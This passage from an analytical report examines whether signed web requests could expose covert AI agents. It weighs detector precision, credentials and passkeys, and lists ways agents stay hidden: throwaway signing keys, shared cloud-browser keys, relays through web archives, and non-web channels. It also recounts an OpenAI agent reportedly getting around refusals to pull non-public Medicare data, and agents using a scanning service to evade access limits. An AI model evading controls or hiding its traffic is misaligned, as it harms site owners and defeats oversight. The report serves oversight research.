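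Ordinary bots lower precision further, and the formula has no term for them. Needham and Craig (2025), in *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases*, put bots at about 23% of requests to the BBC's website, but say their scale is hard to assess because identification is inaccurate. Rescorla and Barnes cite about 35% for Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. Many of these bots are crawlers that a site can recognise by other means, but some are unsigned scripts that a detector could mistake for AI agents. If the invented site also received 50,000 such scripts and the detector marked half of them as agents, precision under universal signing by agents would fall from 9.1% to 2.6%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports that precision depended as much on the mix of harmless cases as on how rare attacks were. Ordinary bots can use Web Bot Auth too, so their operators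 could remove much of this problem by signing.

Some honest operators have a good reason not to sign, however easy it becomes. At the working group's November 2025 meeting, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot that Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, might use to check what price a shop offers an anonymous person. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price. An investigator looking for covert agents may also want to visit sites anonymously.

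The detector's error rates may also be worse in practice than in tests. The formula uses the same hit rate for covert and honest agents, but covert operators will try to lower theirs. If the detector recognised only 30% of covert agents, precision under universal signing would be 3.2%. False positives can also rise. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set detectors of AI-written text to misjudge 1% of human writing in a benchmark, and measured higher rates on real web pages. Its method somewhat overstates the real rates because it counts all flagged text in the comparison pages as mistakes.

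### Where a missing signature means more

All of these figures improve if there are fewer people to flag by mistake. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) illustrates this with a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. If 1% of all essays are AI-written, about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-written. If half of all essays are AI-written, the same detector's figure is 95%.

Some parts of the web have no human visitors at all. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, mentions services that check whether a site is working, networks that deliver copies of its pages and have to identify themselves to its own servers, and programs that use an interface the site advertises for software. A site needs no detector there, since every caller is a machine. With *u* at zero and no detector, the formula becomes:

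precision = *c* / (*c* + (1 − *q*) × *h*)

If the invented site's agents all used such an interface, 9.2% of unsigned callers would be covert when 90% of honest agents sign, and about 50% when 99% do. So even with no people in the traffic, nearly every honest operator has to sign before most unsigned callers are covert. A site can get them to sign by refusing unsigned callers, much as Gmail did with bulk senders, because an honest operator whose software stops working will soon fix it.

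A missing signature is most informative in the places that a covert agent has the least reason to visit, because the agent can use the same site's ordinary pages instead and blend in with human visitors.

Some ordinary websites also have few human visitors. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes the Community Science Institute, which publishes data on water quality in New York State and estimates that AI bots and crawlers produce 80–95% of its traffic. Suppose the invented site kept all its agents but had only 10,000 human visitors. The 1% detector would have a precision of 90% if every honest agent signed, but only 9% if a tenth of them didn't. A site like this could gain a lot from signing, but only if almost all the crawlers and agents that visit it sign.

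A busier site can limit the flag to certain points. According to *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), checking only high-value decisions can raise the share of real attacks among the cases checked, and so improve precision. If covert agents were 5% of visitors opening new accounts, and all honest agents signed, the 1% detector would be right about 83% of those it flagged. These checks would miss an agent that only reads pages.

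#### If people had credentials too

The other way to make a missing signature informative is to give people a credential to show. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) proposes anonymous credentials that could work for both people and agents. As with Privacy Pass, a company that already knows Maya vouches for her without the site learning who she is. MoLE also hides which of the site's trusted companies vouched for her.

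Suppose 90% of the people who visit the invented site have such a credential, covert agents have none, and all honest agents sign. Only 90,000 people would arrive with neither a credential nor a signature. The 1% detector would flag 900 of them along with 900 covert agents, so precision would be 50%. The site would gain as much by cutting its false-positive rate to 0.1% instead.

The people without credentials probably wouldn't be typical, though. They might use unusual browsers, avoid accounts or block anything that resembles tracking. A detector is more likely to mistake such people for agents. If the false-positive rate among them were 5%, the site would flag 4,500 of them and precision would fall to 17%.

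A credential also doesn't show that a person is present. Schlesinger and colleagues want people to be able to let their agents use it, and write that a site cannot tell from the credential alone whether Maya or her agent is visiting. They suggest that a separate group of companies could issue credentials to agents, which would let sites tell agents from people. But that again relies on agents using the credentials meant for them. An agent in Maya's browser could present hers instead, and the site would see no missing credential.

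### Would it help to combine flags from several sites?

A site could check whether other sites have flagged the same visitor before acting on its own flag. Suppose everyone who visits the invented site also visits a second one with an equally good detector, and all honest agents sign. The first site flags 900 covert agents and 9,000 people. If the two detectors make mistakes independently, the second flags 810 of those covert agents and 90 of those people. Requiring both flags therefore raises precision from 9% to 90%.

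Independence is doing nearly all the work here. Some people look like agents everywhere, so a person whom the first site flags is much more likely than others to be flagged again. The result depends on how much more likely:

| Wrongly flagged people whom the second site also flags | People with two flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 90 | 90% |
| 9% | 810 | 50% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 15% |
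| 90% | 8,100 | 9% |

In the last row, the second flag adds nothing, because the second site flags people and covert agents at the same rate. If the second site repeats more than 9% of the first site's mistakes, most visitors with two flags are still people.

Adding more sites doesn't solve this. If half of the 9,000 mistakes come from lasting traits, 4,500 people will be flagged wherever they go. At best, any number of sites would find all 1,000 covert agents and wrongly flag only those 4,500 people, which gives a precision of 18%.

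Whether pooling helps depends on what causes the mistakes. Flags from other sites would correct mistakes caused by one site's design. For example, a checkout form that fills itself in could make every customer on that site look unnaturally fast. Similarly, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, wrongly flagged pages clustered on particular websites, apparently because the detector was reacting to the sites' templates rather than the writing.

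Other causes affect the same visitor at many sites. Wang and colleagues' classifier confused agents that had identical browser characteristics, so it could also mistake a person for an agent if their browsers matched. It would do so at every site that used it. Schlesinger and colleagues describe a similar problem for people who arrive without cookies through a shared or private connection. Sites have little information about them, so they face repeated CAPTCHAs or silent refusals.

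Pooling also doesn't separate covert agents from honest ones that haven't signed, since both are agents and every good detector will flag them. If 90% of honest agents signed and the detectors' mistakes were independent, two detectors would both flag 810 covert agents, 90 people and 8,019 unsigned honest agents. Precision would be 9%, about twice that of a single flag.

Sites would also need to know that they were seeing the same visitor. A signed agent has an address that sites can compare, although Meunier and Major define no way for sites to share their assessments of it. An unsigned visitor has no such address. Sites could compare IP addresses instead, but Nottingham points out that blocking an IP address also affects its other users, and continues to do so indefinitely. Many browsers limit what one site can learn about a person's visits to another, so linking unsigned visits would mean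 tracking people in ways that those browsers try to prevent.

A company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many sites, could link visits more easily than the sites themselves could. But if those sites all rely on its detector, they are likely to make the same mistakes when they flag visits.

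## What can be asked of a visitor that has been flagged?

On the invented site, if every honest agent signs, the 1% detector flags 900 covert agents and 9,000 people. A check on flagged visitors is useful only if covert agents fail it more often than people do. Suppose 95% of the people pass, so 450 fail. If half of the covert agents fail, that is also 450, so covert agents make up half of the visitors who fail. If covert agents pass as often as people, only 45 of them fail, and they make up 9.1% of the visitors who fail, the same as their share of flagged visitors before the check.

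### Asking for a signature

The cheapest check is to ask for the missing signature. The IETF's RFC 9421 defines a header for this, `Accept-Signature`. A site could answer a flagged request like this, with the random value shortened:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
Accept-Signature: sig1=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                  created;expires;
                  nonce="b7Qe...x1A=";
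                  tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The code 403 means the server refuses the request. The header lists which parts of the next request the visitor should sign and which fields it should add. Because the site chooses the nonce, an impostor can't reply with a signature captured earlier. The visitor may ignore the header. Meunier and Major also provide for code 429 ("Too Many Requests") when a visitor reuses a signature or nonce more often than the site allows.

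This check mainly clears honest agents that can sign but didn't. If only 90% of honest agents sign unprompted, the invented site also flags 8,910 honest agents. If half of them sign when asked, precision rises from 4.8% to 6.3%.

Asking a flagged visitor for a signature does not separate covert agents from people. An ordinary browser can't produce the signature, so a person sees a refusal, and the site would have to offer another check on that page. A covert operator can also ignore the header that requests a signature, or register a new domain, sign and pass.

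### Puzzles and confirmations

A CAPTCHA at least gives people a way to pass, but it burdens them more than it burdens a covert operator. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) note in *Personhood credentials* that bots can already send these puzzles to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. All 900 flagged covert agents could get through for less than $9. If the puzzle takes ten seconds, the 9,000 people would spend 25 hours on it in total. Puzzles can also stop the wrong agents. Claude for Chrome declined to solve one in Fayolle and colleagues' tests, but an operator who wants to get in can choose a model that will.

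If the visitor has an account, the site can instead ask its holder to confirm the action, for example through an app or a texted code. This shows that whoever controls the app or phone number approved the action, which can stop a thief who has only the password or an agent that a hostile web page has taken over. It doesn't show who was clicking, since Maya would approve her laptop agent's purchase and a covert operator would approve requests from its own accounts. Adler and colleagues add that virtual phone numbers are easy to get, so running a thousand accounts doesn't require a thousand phones.

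### Passkeys

Reddit already requires some accounts to show that a person is behind them. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced in March 2026 that the check would apply to accounts that seemed "fishy". According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, signs of automated posting trigger the check, most users will never see it, and Reddit may restrict an account that fails.

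For now, Reddit relies on Face ID and passkeys. A passkey is a private key stored on a phone or computer. The site sends a random value, the owner unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the value. In Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*, Huffman says that a human has to touch or look at something, which proves a person is there "or gets you pretty far".

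However, the check shows only that somebody unlocked the device when the prompt appeared. An agent may have written every post before and after that. One person can also unlock passkeys for many accounts. And unless the site demands proof of the device's type, an operator can write software that falsely reports an unlock.

Reddit's approach is close to the argument under test because it also lets honest developers declare their automated accounts. Accounts they register carry an "[App]" label, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). X also makes users of flagged accounts take a test to show they are human (MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026)).

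Neither check applies to a visitor that reads pages without an account. Reddit now plans to make everyone log in. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports that Huffman gave unauthorised scraping and automated traffic as a key reason. This puts the burden on every reader instead of on the few whom Reddit flags.

### Credentials for real people

A passkey doesn't stop one person from running a thousand accounts. Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, which would make this much harder. It shows that an issuer believes the holder to be a real person who has not had a credential from that issuer before. Maya might use one as follows:

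1. She enrols with an issuer, such as a government. She has to give evidence that depends on a real-world step, such as a passport or a visit in person, because an AI system can't turn up at an office.
2. The issuer checks that she doesn't already have one of its credentials, and her phone stores the new one.
3. When shop.example asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the shop that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
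4. Her phone also gives the shop a pseudonym. In one common design, the phone computes it from a secret in the credential and the site's name, so it is always the same at shop.example and different everywhere else.

Like other anonymous credentials, hers doesn't reveal her name or let sites link her visits. But if the shop bans her pseudonym, she can't come back under a new one with the same credential. Her credential is also limited to one per person, which generally isn't true of the anonymous credentials that companies already issue.

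Limiting accounts per credential makes large operations expensive because they need many willing people. If a site accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, each person can open at most five accounts, so an operator who wants 900 needs at least 180 people. Without a limit, one person is enough, and Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI.

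The credential also doesn't show whether Maya handed the session to her agent afterwards. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours, but then the site is relying on a detector again, and the check was supposed to correct the detector's mistakes.

Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could openly lend their credentials to their agents, to show that a real person stands behind each one. They cite the "unraveling result" from economics, which says that if honest parties can easily prove something good about themselves, they will, and observers will then think worse of anyone who stays silent. The argument that signed identity would expose undeclared agents relies on the same inference from a missing signature. But the result assumes that the observer knows there is something to disclose. Adler and colleagues apply it to agents that present themselves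 as agents, whereas a site has no reason to find it odd when an agent that passes for a person discloses nothing.

People who can't get a credential are the most likely to fail the check. Adler and colleagues say that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and that refugees in particular may struggle. They think exclusion is less likely if sites require the credential only for optional extras.

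Another problem is that World, which issues the World ID credential, has struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Until most people hold such a credential, nearly everyone a site wrongly flags would fail this check.

### Testing for an AI model instead

In *Proof-of-Agentness* (October 2026), two researchers at Nankai University test instead whether a language model is taking part. The test is meant for services built for agents, where operators want to keep out scripts that can submit junk without paying to run a model.

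Their software generates a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words by filling a template with invented facts, and adds a question about it. In one example, the visitor had to identify which of two receptors had the higher value on a measure of drug potency, in a report full of similar-looking numbers. Because the software generated the facts, it can check the answer without using an AI model.

Eight language models answered the same 100 questions, and 96.5% of their answers were correct. The weakest model scored 85%. Two simple scripts that relied on keywords and fixed patterns scored 21% and 4%. The models' median times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds.

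These scripts were a weak test of the challenges. A determined programmer could collect enough challenges to work out the templates, so a site would have to keep replacing the templates. The researchers also point out that a client could use a model to pass once and then carry on with a script. More frequent challenges would force such a client to use the model more often, but would also mean more work for honest agents.

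The test might help a site find out whether an AI model is behind a signed request, which a signature can't show. It is no use for exposing covert agents, because an agent that wants to pass for a person can fail on purpose.

The researchers also tried to recognise agents from ordinary browsing. Twelve people, several bots and three kinds of agent did shopping tasks, and four classifiers labelled the visits with an average accuracy of 95.8%. The people in the test data were not in the training data, which avoids a weakness of earlier studies. None of the classifiers mistook a person for an agent, but the test included only 24 human visits, from four people. Even if the visits were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 12%. All the errors were bots labelled as agents or agents labelled as bots. Two of the classifiers labelled about 13% of bot visits as agents, so a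 site that used them would also flag many ordinary scripts.

### Controlling the action

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for senior leaders by a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, advises organisations not to depend on recognising agents. If an agent presents proof of who runs it and what its user allowed, the organisation should check the proof and keep a record. For any consequential action, it should also set a cap, ask for fresh confirmation, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the result. These measures still work when the software presents no proof. In this view, a valid login shows control of an account, but not that a human is using it.

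Suppose somebody logged in as Maya asks a benefits office to pay her benefits into a different bank account. The office allows one such change a month, asks her to confirm it on her phone and sends a receipt to the address it already has on file. It waits three days before using the new account, so that she can cancel. These steps protect her from a thief and from her own agent's mistakes, and the office doesn't need to know which of them made the request.

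Unlike flagging, these limits also apply to agents that look human. The invented site's detector misses 100 of its 1,000 covert agents, while a cap applies to all of them. But the limits affect more people. If 5% of the site's 900,000 human visitors did something that needed confirmation, 45,000 people would have to confirm, compared with 9,000 whom the detector wrongly flags. A site could reduce that number by requiring confirmation only for large or unusual actions, as banks often do.

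Some harms, such as a leak of private data, can't be undone. Limits on single actions also don't prevent problems caused by volume. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them, and says that Know Your Agent won't solve all such problems. The briefing also leaves open whether methods used in payments will work for benefits, health or housing. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) complained in November that no senior figure in the UK government had published a position on agents that use public services, although four regulators had just written to companies about personal agents such as Muse.

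For a shop or a benefits office, controlling actions is probably a better investment than flagging unsigned visitors. But these controls do not expose covert operators, who can stay under the cap, confirm from their own phones and file the receipts. An inspector who wants to know whether a developer is secretly running agents would learn nothing from the controls unless somebody later examined the records.

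### What an outside investigator would need

Sites keep records for their own purposes, and a flag that justifies a CAPTCHA may be useless to anyone else. Before an outside investigator could act on a flagged case, it would have to contain:

- the requests themselves, with their times, IP addresses and any data the visitor submitted, and not just a score
- the traces that led to the flag, the version of the detector, and its measured false-positive rate for similar visitors
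- whether the signature was missing, invalid or impossible to check, and, if there was one, a copy of the key directory from that day, because the operator may since have removed the key
- the checks that the site offered, what the visitor did, and how often people fail the same checks
- a lead to the operator, such as a payment, an account or an IP address that an internet provider could match to a customer, probably under a legal order
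- evidence of concealment, for example that the operator signs on other sites but not on this one, or changed the agent's traces just after a site blocked it

Without the last item, the investigator may have found only an undeclared agent like Maya's.

Unsigned visits also make weaker evidence than signed ones. If a site saves a signed request and the public key, an investigator can check the signature months later and know that the site didn't forge it. Meunier and Major ban shared passwords from their protocol partly to preserve this kind of proof. For an unsigned visit, the investigator has only the site's log, which the site could have altered. A second copy, perhaps from the network company that handled the traffic, would help.

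The site would also have to decide which cases to send. Most of the visitors it flags are likely to be people, and their files would show what they read, what they bought and how they type. It could reasonably send only cases that its own checks had not cleared, and remove the details of other customers who shared the visitor's IP address.

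## Which undeclared agents would stay hidden?

If every honest operator signed, including the makers of local agents like Maya's, the remaining undeclared agents would be mostly covert ones, plus a few that honest companies never meant to let out. Most of these would still leave a record somewhere, though often with a company that has no reason to look at it.

### In the user's own browser

A covert agent in its user's logged-in browser leaves the site and the bank with the same records as Maya's laptop agent: a familiar account, a home connection and an ordinary card payment. The network company in front of the site can also compare the agent's requests with visits to other sites from the same connection. These companies may be able to identify the user, but none of them has a record showing that software was acting for the user.

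The browser's maker may know that the user switched on a built-in agent or installed one as an add-on, but not necessarily what the agent did. The company that runs the AI model probably has the fullest record. Perplexity, for example, could reconstruct a visit if it kept the screenshots its Assistant sends. But if the operator runs a downloaded model on the same laptop as the browser, the only log is on that laptop.

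This method is hard to scale. One browser with one account can do about as much as a fast human, so an operator who wanted a thousand agents would need many accounts and connections. Whoever supplied them might have a record of the operator.

### Behind a throwaway address

A flag for missing signatures also passes over an agent whose operator signs under a throwaway address.

The operator may not even need to buy a domain. Each key file's address counts as a separate identifier, so the operator could create new ones for free with an account at a file-hosting service. Meunier and Major ignore anything after a question mark in the address, because otherwise an agent could "mint" identifiers "at will" from a single file, but they don't limit the number of files. A site could treat all the addresses on one domain as a single signer, but it would then lump together strangers who use the same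 hosting service.

The site can keep the signed requests as proof that the same key signed them all. The company that sold the domain or hosts the key file may have a name, a payment record and the IP address used to upload the file. A new domain also needs a certificate to serve a key directory over HTTPS, and issuers list nearly all certificates in public logs, so anyone can see roughly when the domain came into use. A careful operator would give false details and use a fresh key each time, but others might link two addresses by using the same key, server or bank card for both.

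### Inside a reputable company's traffic

A covert operator can rent a cloud browser from a company that signs for its customers. If all the customers share one key, as Amazon's did in September 2026, a site can't tell from the signature which customer is visiting. The browser company has the customer's account and payment details, and probably the times of each session. This may be the easiest hidden agent to trace once somebody suspects it, because the signature identifies the browser company, and an investigator can ask that company for its records. However, a site is unlikely to ask about a visitor that behaves well.

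Tracing is much harder if the reputable company is the suspect. An AI developer that signs requests from a public product holds the private key, so it could send its internal agents out through the same service, mixed in with its customers' traffic. Only the developer's records would show which requests came from its internal agents. Meunier and Major advise developers to use separate keys for agents they want to tell apart, but each developer decides whether to do so.

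An agent may also send its requests through a service that never agreed to relay them. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sent requests to government sites through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on demand. The government site then receives a request from the archive, and the archive has the record of what the agent asked for. If the archive signed its requests, the agent's traffic would carry a valid signature from a reputable institution.

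### Where web signatures don't reach

Web Bot Auth works only on HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use. An agent that sends email, makes a phone call or controls a remote computer over another protocol has no web request to sign. The mail provider or phone company would have a record, but it might look the same whether a person or an agent was responsible.

An agent can also write code, read internal documents or run experiments without leaving its operator's network, so no outside site would see a request. Nearly all the evidence would be in the operator's own logs. If the operator rents its computers, the cloud host knows how many it used, for how long and how much data went in and out, but usually not what the software was doing. No outside company has even that record if the operator runs its own data centres.

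### Identity, ability and intent

A signature also doesn't show what an agent can do. Meunier and Major use "agent" for any program that makes signed web requests. Their examples are Chromium, the browser that Chrome is based on, and curl, a simple tool that fetches whatever address someone types. A ten-line script that checks prices and an autonomous system that plans and carries out weeks of research could therefore sign in the same way. The operator could replace one with the other and keep the same key and address.

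A signer's behaviour over time can show sites that an agent has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If one address books flights, edits code and argues in a forum, either a fairly general system is behind it or several narrow ones share a key. But a general system that spends all day checking prices leaves the same log as one that can only check prices.

Intent is just as hard to establish. The draft lets an agent add and sign a header stating its purpose. The signature would prove who made the statement, but not that it was true. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, writes that the web's new identity layer will show "who's knocking" but not whether to open the door. Even a true statement of purpose may not help. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026, its task was to research medical spending. An honest declaration of that task would have given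 no warning of what the agent went on to do.

### Checking that a developer builds only narrow tools

Suppose an international agreement lets a developer build narrow tools, such as a system that designs proteins, but not general autonomous agents. An inspector who relies on websites' records can detect an agent only when it acts on the outside world. The developer could train a general agent on its own machines, let it practise on copies of websites, and use it for internal research for a year. Websites would record nothing, just as if the developer had kept to the agreement, so the absence of suspicious visits is very weak evidence of compliance.

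Models sometimes have access to the web during training. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the company's models accessed Australian government sites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". Outside records can therefore contain traces of an unreleased system. But these traces would mostly expose careless developers. A developer that wanted to hide a project could disconnect it from the internet, although its agents might then be less well prepared for real websites.

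### The Medicare portal breach

The website in that case was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which produces reports on spending by Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using documents the government gave to parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

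People disagree about whether the agent hacked the site. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived copies of the site suggest its own code directed visitors to an entrance that needed no login.

OpenAI provided the evidence that exposed the agent. Its security team searched back through billions of training and evaluation runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next day. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer,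 agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

By 25 September, Martin writes, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. Outsiders therefore could not check whether its requests to the website carried a name, an IP address or a signature that pointed to OpenAI, so the case can't show whether a detector would have picked out the agent.

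Much depends on the developer's records. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, concludes that AI developers have the best view of how their models behave. It recommends that the government consider making them report safety incidents within a set time. But developers' records can be hard to search. OpenAI said publicly that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. It has notified more than 100 organisations.

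If OpenAI had signed this agent's requests, Services Australia could have found the company's address in its own logs without waiting for an email. This would work because OpenAI, as far as anyone has shown, had failed to control the agent but wasn't trying to hide it. A missing signature would have been less useful, because the site's ordinary visitors don't sign their requests either. If Albanese's account is right, the repeated refusals were a better reason to investigate.

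Outsiders have linked agents to one another without signatures. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), researchers led by the nonprofit lab Transluce searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents using the service to get around limits on their internet access. Some were part of failed attempts in June to break into the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website. The researchers linked these attempts to OpenAI because the targets, tactics and timing matched those of a group of agents the company had already confirmed as its own.

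This is probably closer to how an outside investigator would find a covert agent than searching for missing signatures. The agents left traces with a third party that happened to publish its records. But those records leave out private scans, and the link to OpenAI depended partly on the company's earlier admission. If an operator admitted nothing, investigators might have thousands of similar requests and be unable to identify who was behind them.

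### Would hiding at least become more expensive?

Supporters of universal signing can reply that it doesn't need to expose every covert agent. The ways around it take money or effort, and many involve another company that keeps records. Long operations also give an operator more chances to make a mistake. If an operator has a 1% chance each week of doing something that links it to an agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%.

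That figure is invented, and a mistake exposes an agent only if somebody examines the right record. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to document the Medicare breach from its own files. Covert operators need only one way to hide, and will usually choose the easiest one that suits their purpose. Stricter checks on new signing addresses would not affect an operator whose agent already passes for a person in an ordinary browser.

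The extra cost of staying hidden depends mainly on scale. An agent that reads a few hundred pages needs one browser and one connection. Copying a large shop's prices every hour, or opening 10,000 accounts, takes far more connections, phone numbers and payment methods. Commercial scrapers and card thieves care about the cost of each attempt, so even a small increase should put some of them off. Raising this cost is therefore a fairly convincing answer for websites that want less abuse.

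This argument is less convincing when an inspector is looking for one well-funded developer. Such a developer could easily pay for accounts and connections, and might worry more about how many employees and suppliers had to keep the secret. Widespread signing could even help the developer hide, if inspectors came to treat signed traffic as accounted for and the developer signed under an unremarkable name. If its agents never left its own network, the developer wouldn't need to pay for those accounts and connections.
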